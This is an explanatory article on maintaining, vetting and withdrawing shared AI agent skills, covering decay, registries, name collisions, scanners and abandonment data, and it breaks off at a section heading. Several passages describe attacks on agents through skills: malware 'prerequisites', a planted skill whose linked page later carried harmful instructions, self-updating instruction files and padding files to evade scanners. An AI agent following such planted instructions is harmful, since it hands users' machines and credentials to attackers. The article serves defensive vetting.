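# Maintaining, updating and withdrawing shared AI agent skills and prompt templates

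## What shared agent skills are and how they go out of date

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in steps by reading files, running commands and calling online services. The folder's main file, a text file named SKILL.md, explains how to do one kind of work, such as reviewing code or filing invoices. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and it is now an open standard that dozens of agents can read. Much of its appeal is that someone who has worked out a good procedure can publish the folder for strangers to copy into their own projects.

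A skill describes tools and services that keep changing after it is written. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 recorded changes on GitHub. They treat skills as a kind of software that people must keep revising as tools, tasks and working environments change. Most of the skills they followed received only limited maintenance, even though they had already excluded every skill file with three or fewer recorded changes.

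An adopter is a person or organisation that uses a skill someone else wrote. The upstream of an adopter's copy is the author's original. An instruction library is a shared collection of skills or prompts, either public or inside one company.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The format has few requirements. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard's public definition, says that SKILL.md opens with front matter, a short block of labelled fields. Only two fields, the name and the description, are compulsory. The name may have at most 64 characters and must match the name of the folder. The description may have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the front matter, in ordinary text with no fixed layout. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as document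 templates or lookup tables.

A skill's upkeep depends heavily on whether it includes scripts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates skills backed only by text from those backed by code, and points out that code has to be maintained like other software, which means numbering the versions, testing them and tracking the other software they need. Skills that mix the two are the hardest to coordinate because the text and the scripts have to stay in agreement.

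An agent reads a skill in stages. When it starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). When a user's request seems to fit one of the descriptions, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md, which the *Specification* recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the scripts and reference documents only if the task requires them.

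So the model chooses a skill based on a sentence or two. In Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard*, Andrew Qu of the web-hosting company Vercel describes a data-analysis agent that runs on roughly 100 skills, whose names and descriptions would take up some 10,000 tokens before any work begins. Qu advises being very descriptive. The team will name a skill something like "aggregating product metrics month over month", and the agent then usually finds the right one for a question about user growth. Staged loading also affects how errors are discovered, because the agent sees a bad description in every session, while a wrong line in a rarely opened reference document can remain for months before it does any harm.

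A prompt template is a reusable text with blanks to fill in, such as "List the unpaid invoices from [supplier] for [month]". A person or a program fills in the blanks and sends the result to a model as its instructions. A template is simpler than a skill because it has no folder or staged loading, and the model doesn't decide whether to use it. SkillsMP, a large catalogue of skills, describes a similar difference between skills, which the model picks to suit the request, and slash commands, which the user types. A template can still go out of date when a tool it mentions changes or when the user replaces the model its wording was tuned on.

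Agents share the file format, but they look for the files in different places. *@skills* (2026) lists 75 coding agents that between them use 54 different project folders for skills, and only 19 use the most common folder. A team that works with several agents can easily end up with several copies of one skill in a single project, each needing the same correction.

### An example

Here is a short skill with invented names throughout. It belongs in a folder called `invoice-archive`.

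```
---
name: invoice-archive
description: Exports a month of invoices to a spreadsheet and
  archives the originals. Use when the user asks to file,
  export or archive invoices.
metadata:
  author: example-org
  version: "1.2"
---

1. Install the Python package sheetread, version 2.3.1.
2. Run: billtool export --month YYYY-MM
3. Get the current tax codes from codes.example.com/v1/tax
4. Use the csv-cleanup skill to correct dates and remove
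   duplicate rows.
5. Ask the user before deleting any original file.
```

The skill's five lines of instructions depend on four things that other people control: a package, a command-line tool, a web address and a second skill. A package is a bundle of code that people install by name, usually from a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A dependency is anything a piece of software needs in order to work. A version is a numbered release, and pinning a dependency means specifying the exact version to use, as step 1 does with 2.3.1. A security advisory is a public notice that certain versions of a package contain a flaw, and it normally gives the number of the version that fixes it.

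The format has no field for any of these dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence of what a skill needs may be scattered across the front matter, the prose and the scripts, so a program cannot list what `invoice-archive` needs without interpreting English sentences. The author could have written "requires billtool" in the optional `compatibility` field, but that field holds free text and, according to the *Specification*, most skills do not need it. Even the skill's own version number is an optional entry under `metadata`. All 163 skills in the library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) have one, but version declarations were sparse across the 1.43 million skills that Jia and colleagues analysed.

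### Four events

Suppose that the makers of `billtool` publish a release in which `--month` becomes `--period`. Step 2 is now wrong, although nobody has touched the skill. If the tool rejects the old option with an error message, the agent at least has a sign of trouble and may find the new spelling by itself. A quieter change does more damage. If `--month` still runs but now selects invoices by payment date where it used to go by issue date, the agent exports the wrong set and reports success. Step 3 is exposed in the same way, since whoever runs the tax-code service can move it without knowing that the skill exists. (An assumption of this kind, stated so that somebody can test it, is an environment contract.)

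The model can change even when the tools don't, and a new model may follow the same wording in step 5 differently. One model might ask about each file, while its successor might ask once for the whole folder, or might not count moving a file and overwriting the old copy as deletion. The model also matches skills to tasks, so a new one may choose different skills. Qu describes one model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, as very good at this matching. Sometimes a model improves enough to make a skill unnecessary. Qu hopes this will happen to many current skills, including Vercel's popular guide to React, a library for building web pages, once models follow such advice unprompted.

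A skill can also go out of date when someone discovers a flaw in a dependency. Suppose a security advisory reports that `sheetread` 2.3.1 lets a specially made invoice run commands on the computer that reads it. No tool has changed its behaviour and the spreadsheets are still correct, so a test of the skill's output would pass. But the skill now directs every agent that loads it to install a version with a known vulnerability. The pin, which protected adopters from surprise changes, keeps them on the flawed release until someone edits the line. The flaw could also be in an indirect dependency, such as something that `csv-cleanup` uses.

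Finally, the owner may change jobs, lose interest or close the account. All five steps of the skill still work the day the owner leaves, but the person who would have renamed the option or raised the version number is gone. If the account is closed, a stranger can sometimes register the vacant name and take over an address that adopters still trust (repository hijacking).

Unlike the other events, the owner's departure causes abandonment rather than decay. A skill decays when it becomes less correct or safe, without being edited, because the tools, models or dependencies around it changed. It is abandoned when nobody will correct it if it goes wrong, whether or not it is wrong now. Either can happen without the other. In the week before its owner corrects it for the new `billtool`, `invoice-archive` is outdated but still has an owner. A checklist for proofreading letters names no tools, so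 it may stay correct for years after its author has forgotten it. Huang and colleagues found that frequent revision is concentrated in a small set of complex, project-specific skills, which is consistent with skills needing more corrections when they depend on more things that change. It is therefore hard to tell from an author's long silence whether a skill is abandoned or has not needed correction. Xiong and Zhang (2026) warn in *After the Party* that a skill's presence in a public catalogue does not imply that anyone maintains it.

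Neither condition implies bad intent, even where the result is harmful. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by intent and by harm, and classes a skill as "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but its behaviour could do damage. The `invoice-archive` skill with its flawed package belongs in that category. The distinction is easy to miss in practice. When the researchers re-examined 157 publicly shared skills that an earlier dataset had labelled malicious, they could confirm malice in only 95. They also left risky skills out of their tests of security scanners, because the scanners do not explicitly distinguish that category. Adopters therefore cannot count on a malware scan to find decayed skills.

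### Why an agent makes stale instructions worse

Programmers have long coped with out-of-date software documentation. A person who follows an old installation guide notices that the screen does not match the text and searches for the current procedure. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) argue that outdated skills are a more serious problem because an agent acts on SKILL.md, "so stale guidance is executed rather than read."

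How much damage follows depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Yang and colleagues note that a skill's instructions can direct the agent to run scripts or call tools with the agent's own privileges, which are often the same as the user's. In the *Scientific Agent Skills* library, 100 of the 163 skills fill in the optional `allowed-tools` field, which lists the tools a skill expects to use. Of those, 94 list a shell, which lets a program run almost any command, and 92 list permission to write files. The field is advisory and does not restrict the agent, and the 63 skills that leave it blank may need just as much access.

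A capable agent will often recover from a command that fails outright, perhaps more quickly than a person would. Outdated instructions that still run but give wrong results are harder to catch. A bookkeeper who has done the invoices every month for years would probably notice that March had fewer than usual. An agent that has just loaded the procedure for the first time has no memory of earlier months, and its user may have delegated the job because they didn't want to look through the invoices themselves.

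### Where people find skills

Public catalogues of skills are called registries, and there are two kinds. ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, stores the skill files themselves. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each time an author publishes a skill, ClawHub creates a new version record that nobody can alter afterwards.

The other kind of registry is an index that points to files in their authors' repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Vercel's *About skills.sh* describes one such index, skills.sh, which covers public skills installed through a particular command-line tool and shows the source repository on each page. SkillsMP scrapes GitHub at intervals for new and changed skills, so it may list an author's skill without the author having asked.

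| Registry | What it keeps | Latest count | Date | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Files, in fixed versions | 85,130 skills crawled | Published November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| skills.sh | Links to repositories | More than 90,000 skills | May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Links to repositories | More than 4 million skill files | 18 September 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

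The number of publicly available skills has grown quickly. Jia and colleagues put the total at 1.43 million, a ninefold increase in three months. Zhang's *Skills-2M* (2026) catalogued 2,119,830 skill records from GitHub in early July, and by mid-September SkillsMP alone indexed more than four million skill files. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July by Xiong and Zhang's counts, though the rate of new listings had peaked in March. These totals can count the same skill many times. In the collection behind *GitSkills* (2026), 50.5% of the files were exact copies of another file.

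Whether a registry stores skill files or only indexes them matters to adopters when an author withdraws a skill. Gao and colleagues tried to fetch the files for all 19,830 skills that had at least 20 installations on skills.sh on 4 March 2026. They retrieved 18,463. The other 1,367, about 7%, were unavailable because their owners had deleted the repositories or made them private, though the index still listed them. A registry that stores the files itself does not depend on the author's repository in this way, but it will also keep serving old versions.

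Either way, installation normally leaves the adopter with a local copy. Qu built skills.sh on that principle and expects people to edit what they download, for instance by swapping in the styling tools their project uses. Copying weakens the link to the original. OpenClaw's installer does record where a skill came from, so that a later update can find the same listing. But Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that skills are shared as snapshots with no record of their upstream repository, path and version. Someone who finds `invoice-archive` in a project a year later and wonders whether a corrected version exists may first have to work out whose skill it was.

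## Checking a skill's name and source before installing it

Finding out whose skill a folder contains is much easier before installing it than a year later. Suppose a colleague recommends `invoice-archive`, and a public catalogue lists several skills with that name or a similar one. The adopter can check the exact name, then the publisher, the repository and path, the content hash, and finally the contents. The first four checks take a few minutes and identify the skill, but only checking the contents gives direct evidence of whether it is safe to use.

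### The exact name

Typosquatting is publishing under a name that closely resembles a trusted one, in the hope that people will mistype or misread it. Package registries have dealt with it for years. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes `loadsh`, which imitated the popular JavaScript package `lodash`, and a researcher whose deliberately misnamed uploads drew about 45,000 downloads over several months. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reports that PyPI, npm and other registries had removed more than 300 malicious packages by August 2019. That total covers all kinds of detected attacks, but the paper cites an industry report ranking typosquatting as the most common tactic.

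A more recent count comes from *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, 2025), which describes a tool in commercial use that looks for confusing names in six package registries. Analysts at the company that runs it have confirmed 301 of the packages it found as real attacks. Jiang also found that 13.3% of real attacks of this type were stealthy at first, so a lookalike can seem harmless when somebody checks it.

A close match between two names is weak evidence of an attack. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) compared npm packages whose names differ by one character and concluded that, for short names, the comparison alone is "bound to be fruitless". *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found that the same author owned both packages in 15% of the PyPI pairs whose names were at most three edits apart. The other 85% could be attacks or accidents. Automatic checks also miss confusable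 names. Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Typosquatting* that existing tools failed to flag the large majority of the pairs they identified.

Much of the checking therefore falls to the person installing the skill. SLSA (2024), a security framework for software supply chains, places the defence at the point where a developer adds a new dependency, and warns that tired or hurried people misread what they are shown. Copying the name from the author's documentation at least avoids typing errors. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) describes a command-line tool that generates likely misspellings of a package name and checks which ones exist. For `lodash`, it finds `lodas`, `lodah` and `1odash` (with the digit one).

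The first large case of malicious skills came early in 2026. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The listings looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section listed another program to install first, which was malware that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 1,184, which the security team Antiy CERT attributed to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

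Koi classes only 29 of the 335 ClawHavoc skills, about 9%, as typosquats, although Li and colleagues describe ClawHavoc as typosquatting at scale. The 29 imitate the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool, with spellings such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`. Most of the others have an ordinary descriptive name with a random ending, such as `youtube-summarize-11y0i`, which nobody would type by mistake. People more likely found these by searching for a task, such as summarising YouTube videos, and an exact-name check does not help someone who has no particular skill in mind. One of the 29 was named `clawhub`, so even someone who spelled the tool's name correctly could have installed malware.

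### Names that many skills share

npm and PyPI give each name to only one package, so a correctly spelled name leads to one place. Skills have no such rule across registries and repositories. Among the 1.43 million skills that Jia and colleagues analysed, 58.73% have the same name as at least one other skill, which comes to roughly 842,000 skills. Of the colliding names, 88.76% occur in more than one repository and 99.31% belong to files with differing contents.

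The last figure counts lightly edited copies along with unrelated skills, because Jia and colleagues compared hashes, which differ if even one character does. It also depends on how many exact copies a collection holds. They found that only 0.52% of their records were identical to another, whereas about half the files in the GitSkills collection were. Still, someone who installs a skill by name alone will often get different instructions from the ones a colleague recommended.

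Sk
ill names can be ambiguous even without an attacker. Under the format, a skill's name should match its folder's, but a folder's name has to be unique only within its parent directory, so many teams can each write a skill called `code-review` without knowing about the others. In practice, 11.57% of the skills have a name that differs from their folder's. Descriptions are little help in telling skills apart, because 25.88% of skills share theirs with another skill. After installation, if a warning about `invoice-archive` gives only the name, adopters can't tell whether it concerns their copy.

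### The publisher

A registry account is weak proof of identity. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, examined how three marketplaces authenticate publishers. ClawHub and an index called SkillsDirectory rely on GitHub logins. The third, skills.sh, has no publisher login and lists a skill when someone installs it through the command-line tool with usage reporting switched on, so a listing there shows little more than that someone once installed the skill.

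Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity. At the time of ClawHavoc, ClawHub accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. An adopter can get better evidence by starting from the website of the organisation that supposedly wrote the skill and following its link to a GitHub account. This can expose an impostor using a well-known name, but not a thief who has taken over the real account. It also doesn't help an adopter assess an honest newcomer who has no website or track record.

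A genuine publisher can also release a risky skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it was meant to do but also included poorly disclosed ways of sending commands to the device without clear access control. ClawHub's automated review marked it as suspicious.

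When people can't verify a publisher, they tend to rely on popularity. Download counts and reviews can be inflated, and in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) saw malicious skills reach significant download counts before they were removed. Popularity may still carry some information. Their scans found almost no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while 13.4% of the 3,984 skills they analysed had at least one. But they compared the top of one registry with the whole of another, so the gap may be due as much to differences between the registries as to popularity. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill on skills.sh gathered more than 1.7 million installations in July, later that year.

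### The repository and path

The full address shows which of several skills with the same name is meant. In the example, it might be the repository `example-org/office-skills` and the path `skills/invoice-archive`. An adopter who starts from a catalogue page should open the repository and confirm that the folder is there, because indexes go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace indexes listed 21,800 skills that no longer existed in the linked repositories.

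The project that contains the skill is also worth checking. A skill for operating a billing tool is easier to account for in that tool's own repository than in an undocumented collection of several hundred unrelated skills, where the files may have come from anywhere. Jia and colleagues found copies of `clawhub1`, one of the names on Koi's list, in a repository unconnected to the account first reported for that skill.

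A correct address can still lead to a bad skill. Li and colleagues recount an experiment from June 2026 in which researchers at Air Security submitted a skill to an open-source community repository. The maintainers reviewed it and accepted it. The researchers then advertised it on Instagram and eventually gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Anyone who checked the repository and path would have found everything in order. (An address can also change hands after its owner gives up the account name.)

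### The content hash

A content hash is a short string that a program computes from the bytes of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two people who get the same hash can assume they have the same file. For a skill, the hashes have to cover every file in the folder, including scripts and reference documents. Comparing them reveals an altered copy at a familiar address or an edit the author made after a colleague reviewed the skill.

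The check is already practical on ClawHub, which supplies hashes through its API. Yang and colleagues used them to confirm, file by file, that their copies of six skills matched the versions ClawHub had scanned. Finding a trustworthy hash to compare with is harder. If the hash comes from the same page as the download, a match shows that the file arrived intact, but anyone able to replace the file there might have replaced the hash too. A hash that a colleague recorded when reviewing the skill is better. A digital signature would be better still, because it ties the files to whoever holds the publisher's key. In June 2026, Koc and colleagues described signing as a proposed step in ClawHub's pipeline that was not yet in place.

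A matching hash is not evidence that the contents were good to begin with, and it covers only what is in the folder. The Air Security skill never contained anything malicious. Its instructions sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they put the harmful instructions on that page after the skill had passed review, so the skill's hash never changed. Li and colleagues cite a survey by the same group, which found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, refer to external instructions that the adopter has no basis for trusting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill that replaces its instruction files with fresh downloads from its operator's server, so a hash taken at installation soon no longer matches the files the agent reads.

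### The contents

Reading a skill is often less work than it sounds, because most skills contain no code. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub skills and in 11.8% to 15.7% of those from their other sources. The front matter needs as much attention as the instructions, since the agent loads the name and description in every session. The adopter should then check anything that someone has to install, download or run to use the skill. Most of the ClawHavoc skills would have failed this check, because a tool that summarises videos should not need someone to download a password-protected archive or paste an unreadable command into a terminal.

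Each package that a skill installs needs its own name check. When a language model drafts a skill, it may include a plausible package name that does not exist. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can then register the name, and the next agent to follow the instructions will install the attacker's code. The skill's author may be unaware of the problem. Looking up the name in the package registry shows whether it is still unregistered. If somebody has already registered it, the lookup succeeds, so the adopter also has to check who publishes the package and whether it does what the skill expects. For `invoice-archive`, that includes checking that `sheetread` is a package for reading invoices.

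Even a careful reader can miss malicious code. Koi found a skill with working code for searching a prediction market and, about 180 lines in, a backdoor that opened whenever someone ran a search. Trying the skill out and watching the agent's replies is a poor substitute for reading the code. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent runs a bundled script, the model sees only the script's output, which can look normal while the script does something else.

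### Why scanners disagree

Several registries run automated scanners and show the results beside each listing. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the results from two registries, along with those from Cisco's scanner and their own analysis using GPT-5.3. The figures are the shares of skills that each tool marked as failing.

| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | – |
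| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

The lowest and highest failure rates, 3.8% and 41.9%, come from different registries and so from largely different skills. The two tools that ran on both registries allow a better comparison. Cisco's scanner failed a similar share of skills on each, which suggests that much of the spread comes from differences between the tools. The GPT-5.3 analysis failed noticeably fewer skills on skills.sh, so the registries probably differ somewhat too.

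Agreement on individual skills was rare. Of the 27,111 skills that all five tools used on skills.sh had analysed, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one tool and 33 by all five.

Some disagreement between scanners is natural because they inspect different things. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal runs dozens of antivirus engines over the bundled files, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the instructions and the powers a skill asks for. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub's review judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. A language model did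 that review, so these two figures measure agreement with the model and cannot establish which scanner was correct. Koc and colleagues conclude that registries need several layers of checking, which seems right.

### Reading the repository around a flagged skill

Scanners usually examine a skill without the project it belongs to. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many alarms would remain if the project were examined too. They drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as serious, and could copy the repositories for 2,887 of them. A model then read extracts from the skill, the project's README file and up to three other files, and assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious.

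No public dataset labels repositories as malicious or safe, so Holzbauer and colleagues could not check their result against known labels. Two researchers instead independently inspected a random 20 of the flagged repositories. Eighteen were still available, and both researchers judged all eighteen benign. With a sample that small, the true malicious share among flagged repositories could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Holzbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a repository that looks innocent and hide the harmful part elsewhere. They describe scanner results as risk signals that need interpretation, and their own score as an aid to deciding what to examine first.

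The study's design further limits what can be concluded from the 0.52% figure. The sample left out ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because its skills have no GitHub repository to examine. In all 15 cases, the repository itself looked suspicious, so the count would probably miss a malicious skill in an otherwise respectable collection, like the one Air Security planted. The study is good evidence that most alarms on GitHub-hosted skills are false, but it does not establish how many skills are malicious.

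### What a scan result can support

Tests on skills already labelled malicious or benign give a better idea of scanner error. Yang and colleagues ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall, skill-vetter running on the model Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. It flagged 31% of the benign skills when running on GPT-5.4. ClawHub's rule-based engine blocked none of the benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

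Results for a single product also vary from test to test. With a language model switched on, Cisco's scanner flagged 17% to 18% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test. The figure was 53.68% in *SkillSentry* (2026), which proposes a rival method, and 67% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). Different thresholds account for some of this variation. Yang and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* used the tool's verdict of safe or unsafe. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public sources into 9,740 skills, found that detectors that caught most malicious skills also flagged many unfamiliar benign ones, while scanners with fewer false alarms missed far more malicious skills.

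Because malicious skills are a minority, even a scanner with the best of these error rates would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the 1.9% that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed in their early-2026 sample. A scanner that misses 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless ones would catch 186 malicious skills but also flag about 617 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. About 9,197 skills would pass, including 14 malicious ones, or about one in 660.

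In practice a pass is probably worth less than that, because attackers adapt to the scanners. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub added VirusTotal scans and its own review system. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available there between February and May, some marked as passed. One had a file padded to 22 megabytes, more than many scanners will process. OpenClaw deleted all five after the team reported them.

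An alarm is most useful when it points to a particular line. In the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined, 36% of the underlying findings concerned access to passwords, keys or local files, which many skills need to work. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it. An adopter can often settle such a case in a minute by looking at the line and considering what the skill is for. A verdict alone is much less helpful. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had its reports.

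A passed scan may be enough for a short proofreading checklist that the adopter has also read, but it is weak grounds for installing a skill that runs scripts with access to a company's accounts. The result applies only to the files the scanner examined, so it is worth recording with their hash.

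## Judging whether a skill is still maintained

Reading and scanning a skill shows what its files contain on the day of the check. Anyone who plans to rely on it for a year also needs to know whether someone will correct it when a tool changes or a fault is found. The date of the last change is the easiest evidence to find, but it is not conclusive.

A skill that has not changed for ten months may be abandoned, or it may be finished, meaning that it needs no more work but its author would still fix a reported mistake. Its history looks the same either way, because a period when nothing needed fixing doesn't show whether anyone would have fixed a problem. Something may even have broken unnoticed during those months, since a skill can go out of date without producing an error log (*Repo2Skill-Evo*, 2026).

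### How common abandonment is among packages

This problem first came up in research on software packages. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* used a date-based measure and counted about 496,000 of some 801,000 npm packages (62%) as abandoned. The paper adds that this is probably too high, since many npm packages are only a few lines long and their maintainers may consider them finished.

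*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It counts a package as abandoned if the maintainer has given notice or if steady activity has stopped abruptly. Maintainers give notice by archiving the repository on GitHub (which makes it read-only), displaying a "no maintenance intended" badge, or writing near the top of the README file that the project is unmaintained. To meet the second condition, a package must have had at least two years with ten or more contributions a year, such as commits (recorded changes) and replies to issues (public bug reports and questions), followed by two years with none. The researchers required none because allowing even three commits a year caught too many packages that were finished but still received an occasional fix.

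By this test, 4,108 of 28,100 widely used npm packages, or 15%, became abandoned between 2015 and 2020. The true share is probably higher, because the silence test needs two years of observation on either side and so could only catch packages that fell quiet in the middle two of the six years. Miller and colleagues also excluded 7,124 packages that never had more than ten contributions in a year, about a fifth of those they could otherwise have assessed, because such low activity looks the same as abandonment. These rarely edited packages are probably the ones that most resemble skills. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) also finds abandonment common among Java libraries, and cites a study of 1,127 repositories from four other ecosystems in which more than half became inactive within four years.

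Few people who depend on an abandoned package do anything about it. Miller and colleagues examined 2,288 projects that used one directly and were still active after it was abandoned. By September 2023, 419 (18%) had removed the package, after 13.5 months on average. The 18% is close to the 17% of projects that installed an ordinary update and well below the 44% that installed a security patch. Some of the inaction is harmless, because a number of these projects later became inactive themselves.

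At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package when its maintainer had announced the end of maintenance as when the maintainer had stopped without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) as the rest, so projects could not have used popularity to predict abandonment.

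The silence test does not yet work for skills because it needs four years of history, and the skill format dates from October 2025. No skill published in that format can have enough history before October 2029. Skills also tend to share repositories, which makes it hard to tell which skill the activity belongs to. Miller and colleagues excluded 940 packages because of this problem. In the collection that Huang and colleagues studied, the average repository holds almost eleven skills, so an adopter should look at the history of the skill's own folder. Notices work better for skills than the silence test does, and an adopter can look for one in less than a minute.

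### What the histories of skills show

Huang and colleagues followed skills on GitHub from 1 September 2025 to 23 April 2026. They started with repositories that had more than three stars and some recent activity, and found 296,051 candidate skill files. They then removed duplicates and files with three or fewer commits, which left 84,200 skills.

Of these skills, 58.5% were changed fewer than five times after they were created, and 4% were changed more than 20 times. Of that 4%, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or material specific to one project. The gap between one change and the next was under a week in 83.1% of cases and over a month in 6.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors adjust a skill rapidly in response to early use until it becomes fairly stable.

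The study also found that 92.5% of skills describe what they do, but only 35.2% contain verification steps, which tell the agent to check its results, and 49.6% include instructions for when a step fails. Authors seldom revise these parts. Verification accounted for 4.7% of the changes and recovery from failure for 7.1%, compared with 18.6% for the steps of the task itself.

Huang and colleagues had a language model label the motive behind each change to 5,628 skills, about 7% of those in their study. Half of the labelled changes (50.37%) improved something that already worked, for example by adding missing detail or rewording a description so that agents would find the skill more often. Few concerned reliability or risk. The model's labels matched human ones 84% of the time in a check of 404 commits, though those commits came from only 27 skills. The labelled skills all had more than ten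 commits and were in repositories with more than 40 stars, so people who edit a skill twice a year could have quite different motives.

### Why these figures give no abandonment rate

The study included only files with at least four commits, one of which created the file. The 58.5% with "fewer than five later changes" therefore generally had three or four changes in under eight months. That is a fair amount of attention for a text file, so the figure cannot be read as the share of neglected skills. The study excluded skills that were published once and never changed, which presumably include most abandoned skills.

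Other figures also cover unchanged skills. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the histories of 7,959 SKILL.md files and found a second version for 40% of them. This is a minimum, because they counted a file as unchanged if its repository didn't download within a time limit. Gao and colleagues studied skills kept inside software projects, and Huang and colleagues give a share for the skills they collected before filtering by history.

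| Study | Skills examined | Source | Changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7,959 | Repositories sampled across levels of popularity | At least 40% |
| Gao and colleagues | 16,244 | Software projects with at least 10 stars | 58.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 296,051 candidates | Active repositories with more than three stars | 64.3% |

The three shares are not directly comparable. For example, Gao and colleagues count a change to any file in the skill's folder, while Wang and colleagues count only changes to SKILL.md. Under all three measures, a large group of skills never changed, and none of the measures can distinguish the finished skills in that group from the abandoned ones.

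The figure for gaps has a different weakness, because it counts only gaps that ended with another change. A skill that changed four times in its first week and then went silent for seven months contributes several short gaps and nothing for the silence. The 83.1% therefore describes the pace of changes while somebody is working on a skill, and can't be used to decide how long a silence should last before an adopter worries. Wang and colleagues found similar bursts, with a median of under three days between versions. Yet 66% of the later changes came more than a week after the first version, so authors do come back to a skill after its first few days, and a quiet month is weak evidence of whether it is still maintained.

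Researchers could calculate a proper abandonment rate using survival analysis, the method used in medicine to study how long patients live. They would have to include every skill published in some period, even those that never changed, and record when each one appeared. They would also have to choose a dated event that counts as abandonment. An explicit notice or a deleted repository would be easy to detect. Failure to correct a confirmed fault within, say, six months would be closer to what adopters care about, but researchers would first have to establish when each skill became faulty.

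Many skills will not have reached that event when the study ends. They are "censored", meaning that the researcher knows only that they lasted at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Miller and colleagues used for the responses of dependent projects, takes account of this:

```
S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time, up to t,
       at which a skill became abandoned

d = skills abandoned at that time
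n = skills still under observation just before it
```

Here S(t) is the estimated share of skills that somebody still maintains at age t. For example, a study might follow 100 skills, of which 10 are abandoned at six months old. Another 40 are only six months old when the study ends, so they drop out of the calculation after that age. Of the remaining 50, 10 are abandoned at twelve months. The estimate is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 0.72, so an estimated 28% of skills are abandoned within a year. Dividing the 20 abandoned skills by 100 would give 20%, which is too low because 40 of the 100 were never observed for a full year.

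The method assumes that skills drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to abandonment. Discarding deleted repositories would break that assumption and make skills look better maintained than they are. A study would also need to run for years, since less than eight months of data cannot show what happens in a skill's second year.

### Activity without upkeep

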